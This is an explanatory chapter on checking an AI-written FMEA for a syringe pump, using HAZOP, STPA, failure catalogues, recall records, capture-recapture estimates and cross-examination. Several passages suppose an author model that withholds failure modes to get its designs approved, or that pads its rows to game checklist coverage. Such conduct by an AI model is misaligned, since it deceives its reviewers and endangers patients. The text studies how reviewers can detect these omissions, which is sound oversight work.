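A reviewer who writes the lists for a grid can forget things too. Three outside sources can help the reviewer remember them: guide words that prompt people to consider how a function might go wrong, catalogues of how standard parts fail, and records of incidents and recalls.

### Guide words

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. Its international standard, IEC 61882, has seven basic guide words and four more for timing and order. The table applies them to one function of the invented syringe pump, pushing the plunger at the set rate.

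| Guide word | Example for "push the plunger at the set rate" |
|---|---|
| No | The motor stalls |
| More | The plunger is loose in its holder, and the drug runs in by gravity because the pump sits above the patient |
| Less | The nut slips on a worn thread |
| As well as | Air goes in with the drug |
| Part of | The plunger stops before the syringe is empty |
| Reverse | After a blockage, the motor backs off and draws blood into the line |
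| Other than | The syringe is wider than the controller assumes, so the calculated speed gives too much drug |
| Early | The pump starts while the nurse is still connecting the line |
| Late | Slack in the drive delays the first drug by several minutes |
| Before, after | The pump starts before the nurse opens the clamp on the line, and pressure builds up |

The FMEA's row about the worn lead screw covers the guide word "less". For each of the other guide words, the reviewer looks for a row or a reason to rule the failure out.

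Four of HAZOP's guide words ("as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than") prompt questions that the grid's five deviations don't clearly cover. Adding all four would expand the grid from 160 cells to 288, so the reviewer might use them only for functions that can directly harm the patient. HAZOP's list, in turn, has no word for "intermittent", the deviation that led the reviewer to the jerky plunger.

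STPA's four types of unsafe control action apply to commands. Take the controller's command to run the motor:

- Not given when needed: after the nurse clears a blocked line, the controller waits for a confirmation that the nurse doesn't know about.
- Given when unsafe: the controller runs the motor while the nurse is changing the syringe.
- Too early, too late or in the wrong order: the controller switches to a new dose rate before the nurse has confirmed it.
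- Stopped too soon or continued too long: the controller keeps up the fast starting rate after the first dose is complete.

All four of these can happen without any part breaking, so an analyst who asks only how each part could fail may miss them.

Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019), in *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, give an example from a radiotherapy machine. An earlier FMEA by another team had listed treating the wrong patient as a failure and "lack of attention" as its cause. Using STPA, Yamaguchi and Thomas asked why an operator might start the machine with the wrong patient on the table, and found five scenarios. In one, the intercom connects to the wrong room, and a patient with a similar name answers "yes" when the operator asks who is there. The operator is paying attention and the intercom works. Knowing this leads to better safeguards, such as locking the machine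 until someone scans a wristband that matches the treatment file.

Yamaguchi and Thomas also report that their STPA covered more kinds of cause than the FMEA. That comparison is based on only ten scenarios, and three of their five categories contain one scenario each. Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

Like the grid, guide words can't reveal problems with a function that nobody listed. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* gives the same warning about HAZOP-UML, a version of HAZOP that applies the words to formal diagrams of a system. The words also don't supply answers. "More" prompts the reviewer to ask how the patient could get too much drug, but someone still has to identify the loose plunger as a possible cause.

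### Catalogues of failure modes

Published references already cover many of the failure modes of standard parts. The US military's reliability handbook, MIL-HDBK-338B, lists how common electrical and mechanical parts fail and roughly what share of failures each failure mode accounts for. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, has an annex of example hazards.

To use a catalogue, the reviewer looks up each type of part on the parts list and checks that every failure mode listed for it has a row in the FMEA or a reason for exclusion. The pump's FMEA has a row for a pressure sensor that reads too low. A catalogue might add a sensor that reads too high, which would stop the infusion with a false alarm, and one that sticks at a normal reading, which would hide a blockage even if the zero point hadn't moved.

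This is quick work, and a second AI system could do most of it. But a catalogue describes each part separately. The entry for a battery doesn't list what else runs on it, so it won't help anyone find the silent alarm.

An omission in the catalogue also affects every analysis based on it. In *A comparison of automatic fault tree construction with hazard and operability study*, the Finnish researchers Suokas and Karvonen (1985) compared HAZOP studies by people with fault trees that software had built from stored models of each component. They used part of a phenol plant and a system that feeds black liquor, a by-product of papermaking. The software missed some of the dangerous deviations that people had found with HAZOP, mainly because the component models were incomplete, but it identified some causes more accurately.

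### Incident and recall records

Records of past failures include some that no analyst had predicted. Many such records exist for infusion pumps. In *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019) analysed 70 of the FDA's most serious recalls from 2001 to 2017. An important risk was delivery of too much or too little fluid, and the main direct cause was component failure.

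Gao and colleagues also describe a case in which pumps at one hospital stopped for no apparent reason. Investigators found corroded or damaged connectors between the pump module and its control unit. Drawing on this case, the reviewer of the syringe pump can ask which of its connectors could corrode and what would stop if one did. In the invented ward, cleaning fluid already gets into the pressure sensor, so a nearby connector is an obvious candidate.

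Incident reports give a different picture from recalls of what goes wrong. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* describes a 2010 meeting, organised by the FDA and a medical device association, that considered 56,000 reported incidents involving infusions. Speakers emphasised that mistakes in using the pumps accounted for a high share of the serious events. Companies recall pumps when the product has a fault, so recalls probably overrepresent broken parts, while hospital staff also report mistakes that no recall would fix. A reviewer who checks only recalls could therefore mistake an FMEA full of component failures for a thorough one.

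Records also need sorting. A reviewer can restate each one without the brand and model, then ask whether the same thing could happen to this design before looking for a matching row in the analysis. Language models can help with this work. Renu (2025) tested them in *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*, using recall data from the US road safety agency, which has published about 247,000 records.

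Renu picked child seats, whose data had 262 distinct pairs of defect and consequence, and brake lights, whose data had 234. Renu uploaded each dataset to Microsoft Copilot and asked for the ten most common defects, with a failure mode, root cause and severity for each. Renu then told Copilot to ignore the file and write ten from general knowledge.

The entries based on recalls were more specific. For child seats, Copilot used the recalls to list a buckle that fails to engage and one that takes too much force to release. Without them, it listed "defective chest clips". The recall-based root causes also contained fewer alternatives joined by "or", which would make them easier for an engineer to check.

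Telling a model to ignore a file it has just read is a weak control, but any remaining influence from the file would probably have made the two lists more alike. Renu compared the lists only by reading them and didn't count omissions, which is a bigger problem for a reviewer. Asking for the ten most common defects also excludes rare ones, even if they are severe. For the syringe pump, the reviewer should ask for every distinct failure mode in the records.

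Renu also analysed the recalls by hand. Copilot's list covered more components than Renu's but gave only one failure mode for each, where Renu's gave several. If machine-written FMEAs follow the same pattern, they will look complete to anyone who checks that every part has a row. A table with only 44 rows for a pump with 40 parts is suspect because it averages about one failure mode per part.

### Measuring what a method catches

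In a doctoral thesis from 1985, Jouko Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, evaluated HAZOP and a method for analysing workplace safety. Suokas used three measures, which Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, write out as formulas:

- Reliability = hazards that one person or team found / all hazards found in the experiment.
- Coverage = hazards found with the method / all hazards found in the experiment that the method is meant to find.
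- Validity = hazards in accident reports that the method also found / all hazards in accident reports.

Caseley and colleagues report that Suokas found 89% coverage and 71% validity for HAZOP. Reliability for hazards reached 100% in one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the events that could lead to an accident and the permanent features that made one more likely.

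The 89% doesn't count hazards of a kind that HAZOP isn't meant to find, or any that nobody in the experiment found. The 71% comes from a harder test, because accidents can involve hazards outside a method's scope. It means that 29% of the hazards in the accident reports were missing from the HAZOP results. This figure can also leave out hazards, since some may never cause an accident while anyone is keeping records.

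Suokas blamed omissions partly on how people search when they use these methods, relying more on rules of thumb than on a fixed procedure. Experience didn't reliably help either. Caseley and colleagues mention that in one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

A reviewer can calculate validity for an FMEA. For example, if recalls and incident reports describe 16 different failure modes the syringe pump could have, and 12 of them have rows in the FMEA, validity is 75% (these figures are invented). The four missing failure modes are more useful than the percentage because the reviewer can add them straight away. The comparison of hospital FMEAs with incident reports was a test of this kind.

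A later study gives a rough idea of which failures such a test is likely to find. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank, then judged which contributing factors four methods, including FMEA and HAZOP, would have identified. Validity was 55% overall, 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, misdiagnosis of what the plant was doing, and design errors.

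Nobody had applied the four methods to those plants. The percentages are estimates by evaluators who already knew what had gone wrong, and hindsight could easily have made the failures seem more predictable. The order of the percentages matters more than their exact values, and it makes sense because drawings show equipment but not problems like a misleading shift report.

### Running two methods on one system

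If each method tends to miss different things, a second method should find some of what the FMEA leaves out. Studies that applied two methods to the same system mostly support this.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA produced 22. Matching the lists leaves 30 distinct hazards, of which 11 are on both, 11 only on the STPA list and 8 only on the FMEA list. (A diagram in the paper gives 9 for STPA alone, apparently because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards.) STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals between parts.

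The most interesting result is that neither list includes a human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this system doesn't involve much human input, but it relies first on the driver noticing a warning and reacting to it. The STPA also rated a missing warning as negligible, on the grounds that the automatic brakes would prevent a collision if everything else worked, which is the kind of assumption that hid the pump's silent alarm.

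*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared a healthcare version of FMEA with SWIFT, in which a facilitator asks "what if" questions based on guide words. Two matched groups of five staff analysed the same London service for patients on blood thinners. The FMEA group listed 72 risks in a six-hour session and the SWIFT group listed 61 in two hours. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. Neither list overlapped much with the risks already known from staff interviews, board meetings and investigations of past incidents.

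A different group of people used each method, so the differences may not come from the methods. The two English hospital teams both used FMEA, and each still found only about a third of the other's failures, so a second group using the same method might have added just as much. This hardly matters to a reviewer, as long as the model that wrote the analysis doesn't also apply the second method.

Fault trees can also find problems that STPA misses. Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026), in *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, analysed equipment that warns a pilot of a stall and pushes the aircraft's nose down if the pilot doesn't react. They list 31 unsafe control actions from STPA and say that nine were missing from both their fault trees and their functional hazard assessment, a ranked list of ways the system's functions can fail. Three combinations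 of faults appeared only in the fault trees.

The count of nine may be too high. One of the two highlighted examples is an error in the measured angle of the wing that the pilot isn't told about, and the functional hazard assessment already lists such an error as catastrophic. The STPA version adds that it happens during extreme manoeuvres. The other example, in which the equipment pushes the nose down too late because a sensor keeps dropping out, is more clearly new.

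Each of these three studies is a case study of one system. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. The experiment didn't measure how many real hazards each method missed.

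Few teams use a second method. Of the 62 radiotherapy studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used only one and 12 used two.

### Signs of a gap

A reviewer with only an hour can look for a few kinds of row that a complete FMEA would almost certainly have.

- No row has a cause that affects several parts at once. Neither the one-failure-at-a-time rule nor a parts catalogue leads an analyst to the shared battery.
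- No row involves human error. Nurses set up the pump, and people who make mistakes with infusion pumps cause a lot of serious harm.
- No row concerns maintenance or storage. Designers mostly picture the pump in use, and maintenance errors were among the hardest contributors to identify in the Finnish study.
- Every row starts with something broken. The analyst probably never asked what happens when the pump does exactly what its designer intended, such as resuming at the last patient's dose rate.
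- The newest part of the design has few severe rows. Past failures offer the least help there, so a short list of minor problems more likely reflects a lack of information than unusual safety. It's also where a model could withhold rows with the least risk of discovery.

To check for the last sign, the reviewer can mark what is new in the design and count each part's rows with a severity of 8 or more.

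There can be innocent explanations. For instance, some manufacturers analyse user mistakes in a separate document, which the reviewer should then ask to see. Splitting the work creates its own risk, because each team may assume the other is dealing with whatever crosses the boundary. Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, recommends examining each boundary twice, once from each side, and asking both times what could cross it in each direction. If one FMEA covers the pump's motor and another its sensors, this would give two chances to notice that heat from the motor can upset the pressure sensor.

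### What a full checklist leaves out

All of these lists come from experience with earlier products. Suppose the AI designer replaces the pump's motor and lead screw with wires that shorten when an electric current heats them. The wear and jamming listed in a catalogue entry for lead screws no longer matter, but strong sunlight might heat the wires with no current flowing, making them shorten and push drug into the patient.

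Guide words handle this change better than catalogues do, because the pump still has to push the plunger and a reviewer can still usefully ask what would make it push "more". But the reviewer would have to know enough about the wires to think of sunlight. Recall records could even be falsely reassuring. They contain many cases of pumps delivering too much drug, so the FMEA will probably have a row for that effect that lists an old cause.

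Renu cites a failure that designers didn't predict, in airbags made by the Japanese company Takata. The chemical that inflated them could explode after long exposure to heat and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. Carmakers had sold millions of cars before anyone noticed the problem. Renu counts 26 deaths and 67 million recalled airbags. Recall records are now a good source for this failure, but they couldn't have helped the original designers.

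Full coverage of a checklist is weak evidence that an analysis is complete. As with an expert's answer key, real failure modes missing from the checklist don't affect the score, so coverage stays at 100% whether there are none of them or a hundred.

Suppose the original pump and the one with heated wires each have 60 real failure modes. The checklist contains 54 of those for the original pump and 24 of those for the new one. If the author model writes a row for every applicable item and nothing else, both FMEAs have 100% coverage, but the first contains 90% of the real failure modes and the second contains 40%. (All of these figures are invented.)

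The author model has probably read the same lists. Most guide words, catalogues and recall notices are public, and a model can produce a row for each item with little analysis of the design. A test can easily reward this, as *RECALL-MM* (Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues, 2025) shows. It gave a language model descriptions of recalled consumer products, based on photographs, and asked it to choose from ten types of hazard. An answer counted as correct if it included the hazard behind the recall. There was a good reason not to penalise extra choices, since a recall notice may mention only one of a product's hazards, but a model that picked all ten every time would have scored 100%.

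A reviewer who counts how many checklist items have a row is using much the same scoring rule. It's better to pick some items and check whether their rows deal with this particular pump. For the guide word "reverse", a thin row might read "plunger moves backwards due to motor fault". A useful one would identify when the controller reverses the motor, how far the plunger moves and whether that is enough to draw blood into the line.

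The reviewer can also withhold some of the lists from the author model. If the company tells the model to use HAZOP's guide words, the reviewer can check the result with STPA's four types of unsafe control action and a file of incidents that the model hasn't seen. Customer complaints that the company never published work well, and so do recalls from after the model's training ended, provided it couldn't search the web. A model can still do well on these because it has read about similar failures, which is fine if its rows fit the design. But if it covers nearly everything on the lists it was given and much less of the withheld file, its coverage of the given lists mostly shows that it can follow a list.

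## Comparing two independent analyses to estimate what both missed

A second analysis of the same design can give a rough estimate of how many failure modes are still missing from an FMEA. Guide words, catalogues and incident files can each add rows, but they don't provide that estimate. If two analysts work separately, the more their lists overlap, the fewer failure modes there probably are left to find.

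Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a later catch are marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

### The formula

Suppose the syringe pump has N real failure modes, and nobody knows N. One analyst lists n1 of them, another lists n2, and m are on both lists. The second analyst has therefore found m of the n1 failure modes on the first list. If that list is a fair sample of all the pump's failure modes, the second analyst should have found the same share of the whole:

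m / n1 = n2 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m.

The two lists contain n1 + n2 − m different failure modes. Subtracting that from N gives the number that both analysts missed, which simplifies to (n1 − m) × (n2 − m) / m.

In an invented example, the author model lists 48 real failure modes, a service engineer lists 40, and 30 are on both lists. The engineer found 30 of the model's 48, or 62.5%. If the engineer's 40 are also 62.5% of all the real failure modes, the total is 64. The two lists contain 58 different failure modes, so about six are on neither.

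### Two defence contractors

Caseley and colleagues tried the formula on a real project for the UK Ministry of Defence. Two contractors competing to supply equipment for a land vehicle worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and spent almost the same time on the related safety tasks (344 and 350 hours). An independent safety auditor compared their hazard lists halfway through this phase of the project. A different auditor, who hadn't seen the first comparison, repeated it at the end.

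| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Different hazards found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Midpoint, without optional extras | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

The top row includes optional extras that the customer later dropped, so the fairer comparison is between 67.5 and 46.9. On that basis, the contractors had found 67% and 49% of the estimated total by the midpoint, and 85% and 87% by the end. By the final estimate, only about one hazard was missing from both lists.

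Caseley and colleagues suggest that the contractors' work had matured. That may partly explain the greater overlap, but the number of different hazards also fell from 56 to 46, and a better search shouldn't reduce that number. The contractors may have merged or dropped some entries, or the second auditor may have matched entries more generously than the first. The greater overlap is therefore only weak evidence that few hazards were left to find.

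The contractors were also designing different equipment, which explains some of the mismatches. A hazard that exists in only one design looks like something the other contractor missed. An FMEA reviewer can avoid this problem by giving both analysts the same design.

Deciding which entries match is a harder problem to avoid. The auditors quickly paired hazards that differed only in wording, but others needed judgement. One contractor listed "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level", which could also cover noise that gives away a unit's position to the enemy. One listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals as three hazards, while the other had the single entry "human error". Some entries had no match, including two fairly obvious ones, excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation.

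Overlooking a match makes the estimate too high, and accepting a false one makes it too low. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 55, with about four hazards missing from both lists instead of one.

Matched lists also let a reviewer compare ratings. The contractors agreed on the severity of 23 of the 35 shared hazards. For two others, one contractor rated the severity negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials.

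### The hospital teams

The two English hospital teams each listed 50 failures, with 17 in common, so the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures in total. The teams named 83 between them, so about 64 would be missing from both lists.

This estimate is a new calculation from counts by Shebl's team, who didn't publish it themselves. It's imprecise because the overlap is small. Chance alone could put the total between about 100 and 185. If five more of the failures appeared in both analyses but were worded differently, the estimate would drop to 114.

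### When some failures are easier to find

The formula has a more serious weakness, which affects even analysts who work separately and match their lists perfectly. Suppose a design has 100 real failure modes. Fifty are easy, and each analyst has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other 50 are hard, and the chance is 10%. On average, the analysts would get these results:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
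|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure modes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| On each analyst's list | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| On both lists | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
| On neither list | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 failure modes in total. The analysts found 59 different ones between them, so the estimate implies that they missed two, when they actually missed 41.

The estimate is too low because the first list overrepresents failure modes that are easy to find. They make up nine-tenths of its entries, so the second analyst finds 82% of that list but only 50% of all the failure modes.

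In theory, the reviewer could fix this by estimating the easy and hard failures separately, which gives the correct totals of 45 × 45 / 40.5 = 50 easy failures and 5 × 5 / 0.5 = 50 hard ones. But nobody knows in advance which failures are hard. Real analysts would also usually have no hard failures in common, or just one, and the formula gives no answer when the overlap is zero.

Caseley and colleagues warn about an extreme case, in which everything on a short list is also on a longer one. The formula then implies that the longer list is complete, although the analyst who wrote the shorter list may have searched quickly and written down only the obvious hazards.

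Analysts with different specialities cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If a nurse and an electronics engineer each list 30 failure modes of the pump and have three in common, the formula gives a total of 300, but the overlap may be small only because they looked at different parts of the pump.

### Tests on software inspections

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents with known defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used requirements documents that professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected separately. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more inspectors, estimated the number of defects from each team's results, and compared the estimate with the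 true number.

Most estimates were too low. The researchers tested six estimation methods, looking for one with a typical error of no more than 20% and no extreme errors. None met that standard with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the method they eventually recommended, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, was typically 27% too low. Another method's worst estimate was 15 times the true number. With four or more inspectors, the methods that allow for harder defects had typical errors of 5% to 16%, according to the same team's earlier report, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*.

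This is a problem for FMEAs, which rarely get even a second analyst. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) reports more favorable results for pairs. In its simulations, a method that allows for inspectors of different ability always produced an estimate and behaved predictably when its assumptions held. The simple formula already allows for differences in ability, but its weakness is the assumption that every defect is equally easy to find.

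Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that estimates were too low because real inspections don't fully meet the assumptions. Their inspectors looked for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text. The estimates improved but were still too low when the researchers separated out the mistakes that more than 40% of inspectors had found. The estimates were too high when they separated out the mistakes that only one inspector had found.

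The estimate can be too low or too high. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, studied requirements documents from student projects that contained the students' accidental defects. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

One proposed refinement, from Chun (2006) in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, accounts for how closely the inspectors' results correlate. But *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most research had evaluated the methods and that reports of people applying them were still needed.

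### Running the same model again

Four human analysts are expensive, but a company can run a language model 20 times for very little. It could then treat each run as a separate analyst and use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which is designed for many samples:

N = S + f1 × (f1 − 1) / (2 × (f2 + 1)).

Here S is the number of different failure modes found, f1 is the number that appear in exactly one run, and f2 is the number that appear in exactly two. In an invented example, 20 runs find 70 failure modes, of which 20 appear once and nine appear twice, so the estimate is 70 + 19 = 89. The estimate is higher than S because, if many failure modes turn up only once, others probably haven't turned up yet.

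Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, applied this formula to short instructions that improve a prompt. They collected the instructions from web searches, a language model and an automatic optimiser. They treat the result as a lower bound and point out that it covers only instructions their sampling process hasn't produced yet, not instructions that no process could find.

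The same limit applies to an FMEA. Repeated runs only estimate how many failure modes a model will eventually list when given that prompt. If the author model's analyses are always based on the alarm having power, the silent alarm won't appear in 20 runs or be counted in the estimate.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) had language models search software for security flaws, with two runs for each of 24 configurations. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the confirmed flaws found in either run were found in both. With those overlaps, the two-list formula gives an estimate of the flaws both runs missed that is at most about 30% of the number they found, and under 1% for the most consistent model.

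The true figures were much higher. All the models together found 265 flaws, and no configuration found more than 160, so even the best one missed at least 105, or 66% of the number it found. There may be more flaws that none of the models found.

A reviewer can at least check whether an estimate is stable. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose a check for similar estimates in automated software testing. They say the accuracy of those estimates has been hard to judge for lack of programs with known answers. Their check changes the size of the samples, which in theory shouldn't affect the result. Someone with 20 runs of an FMEA could combine them into ten pairs and calculate the estimate again. If the two estimates differ widely, neither is very reliable. Even if they agree, there may be failure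 modes that the model would not list in any run.

### Using a different model

Different models find different flaws, but the benefit of using several models instead of rerunning one can be small. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 known security flaws. Four runs of the best model found 65 of them, and one run from each of the four leading models found an average of 68. All 40 runs together (four from each model) found 84, so every model missed the other 11.

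One reason may be that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company were more likely to share errors, and so were accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

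Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their mistakes were independent. The simplest form of the measure is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, they score 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Their version also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

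Writing an FMEA is more like answering an open-ended question than taking a multiple-choice test. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. Answers from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar on a measure based on meaning, and some shared whole phrases.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this result is weaker than it looks, because answers to the same request naturally share a topic and a format. Even when two answers expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang's team treated as a sign of convergence. But pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so the objection doesn't explain the whole effect.

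Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, while 23 other comparisons each appeared fewer than seven times. If models list failure modes in a similar way, a few obvious ones will be on every list and many unusual ones will be on one list or none, a pattern that makes capture-recapture estimates too low.

None of these studies measured whether two models leave the same rows out of an FMEA. But their shared wrong answers and ideas make it likely, especially when both models learned about pumps from the same published documents.

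### Failure modes that an author withholds

Capture-recapture can still estimate the total number of failure modes when the author withholds some, but only if the second analyst doesn't withhold them too. Suppose the pump has 100 real failure modes and each analyst has a 50% chance of noticing any one of them. The table uses these invented figures to show the average results in two cases: when only the author model withholds a particular 20 modes whenever it notices them, and when both analysts withhold those same 20.

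| Who withholds the 20 | On the author's list | On the second list | On both | Estimated total | Estimated missing from both | Really missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Author only | 40 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 |

The estimate is still right when only the author withholds failure modes, because the second analyst finds half of the author's list and half of everything else. The second list also contains ten of the 20 withheld failure modes, which the reviewer can add to the FMEA.

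When both analysts withhold the same 20 failure modes, those modes never enter the calculation, so the formula in effect estimates the total for a pump with only 80. The estimated number missing falls from 25 to 20, while the real number rises from 25 to 40. This could happen if the second analyst is a copy of the author model, or another model whose training gave it the same reasons to get designs approved.

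The middle row is also optimistic. If the author withholds mainly failure modes that outsiders rarely think of, the second analyst will find fewer of them and the estimate will be too low.

### Choosing the second analyst

The best second analyst is as likely to find a failure mode the author left out as one it listed. For the pump, a service technician, a nurse or an engineer from another manufacturer will probably come closer to this than another language model would, because their knowledge comes partly from working with pumps. One person may know only part of the design, so a small mixed team is better.

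If the second analyst has to be a model, choosing one from another company isn't enough. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 703 pairs of models. They measured how similar two models' writing was by how much text from one helped a program compress text from the other. They then scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on other tests, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference.

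A company could use this measure to choose between several candidate models. Choosing this way reduces the overlap in errors by about half at best. The most different model may also analyze failures poorly, so the company should first check that the model can find known failures in an older pump.

The second analyst should get the design documents but neither the FMEA nor the author model's explanation of its design. If that explanation assumes the alarm's power supply works, the second analyst could overlook the same failure. Both analysts need the same ground rules and level of detail, or matching their lists will be guesswork. Someone other than the analysts should then match the lists twice, once strictly and once generously, and report both estimates.

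If the two estimates are close, matching errors probably aren't making the result much too high. The reviewer should also check that the analysts covered the same parts of the pump. The main remaining risk is that both found the same easy failures, which makes the estimate too low, so it's best treated as a lower bound. If the analysts have found 58 failure modes, an estimate of 64 is a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of 59 isn't a good reason to stop. In the example with easy and hard failures, the analysts had found 59 and the formula estimated a total of 61, but 41 were still missing.

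## Questioning the model that wrote the analysis

A reviewer who estimates that six failure modes are missing still has to find out which six, and the model that wrote the analysis may be able to name some of them. It has processed the whole design, and if it left out a failure through low effort, a better question may be enough to elicit it. But a model may also agree that a failure is possible when it isn't, so the reviewer needs a way to score the answers as well as a list of questions.

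### The questions, in order

| Step | Sample question about the pump |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask openly what is missing | "How could this pump harm a patient in a way that has no row in your table?" |
| 2. Ask a closed question for each blank cell of the grid | "Could the pump fail to call the staff while a porter is moving the patient? If so, how, part by part?" |
| 3. Describe an accident and ask how the design could cause it | "A patient came out of the lift with the pump stopped, and nobody had heard an alarm. How could this design have led to that?" |
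| 4. Put the same questions to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the FMEA | "Here are the design documents for a syringe pump. Could it fail to call the staff while a porter is moving the patient?" |
| 5. Ask what the model considered and dropped | "Which failure modes did you think of and then leave out or merge into another row, and why?" |
| 6. Include failures that can't happen | "Could the drive belt slip if cleaning fluid gets on it?" (The pump has no belt.) |
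| 7. Confirm every new failure mode outside the conversation | "What could we measure on a prototype to find out whether this happens?" |

The open question comes first because the later questions contain hints. Once the reviewer has asked about the alarm and the porter, the model can describe a silent alarm whether or not it had identified one before. The accident question states the outcome but leaves the model to find the cause, so it should mention the lift and the silence but not the battery. A reviewer can write one accident question for each serious outcome, and recall notices are a good source of accidents.

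The reviewer can save the session at the point where the model finished the FMEA and return to it before each new step, so that one step doesn't influence the next. The impossible failures are best mixed randomly among the closed questions, because a model given them all in one batch might detect the pattern.

Step 5 only makes sense in the original session, because the author model's reasoning there may contain failure modes it considered and rejected. A fresh copy could only guess at them, as would the author model if the software has discarded that reasoning.

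### Specific questions and general ones

The case for asking many narrow questions goes back to an early experiment on cross-examination. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one language model made a factual claim and a second model questioned the first about it. The second model could be a copy of the first with different instructions. It asked some questions, followed up for up to five rounds, and then decided whether the claim was true. In one example, the first model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, but contradicted this by answering "Hymenaeus" when the second model asked who the Greek god of marriage is.

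Across four sets of general-knowledge questions, cross-examination caught over 70% of the false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught between 18% and 36% of them.

The models are old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Cohen's team also tested false statements rather than omissions. But a reviewer can sometimes expose an omission by finding a contradiction. The pump's battery row lists the alarm as a control, which implies that the alarm works when the battery is flat. Without mentioning that row, the reviewer can ask the model what powers the alarm, and then which parts still work when the battery is flat. If the answers are "the battery" and "none of them", they contradict the row, and the reviewer has found the silent alarm without thinking of it first.

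The same two questions work for any safeguard in the table. They won't reveal a failure mode that nothing in the table points to, such as the plunger that sticks at low dose rates.

Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had put in to mislead. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) also reports that larger models were better at criticising their own work.

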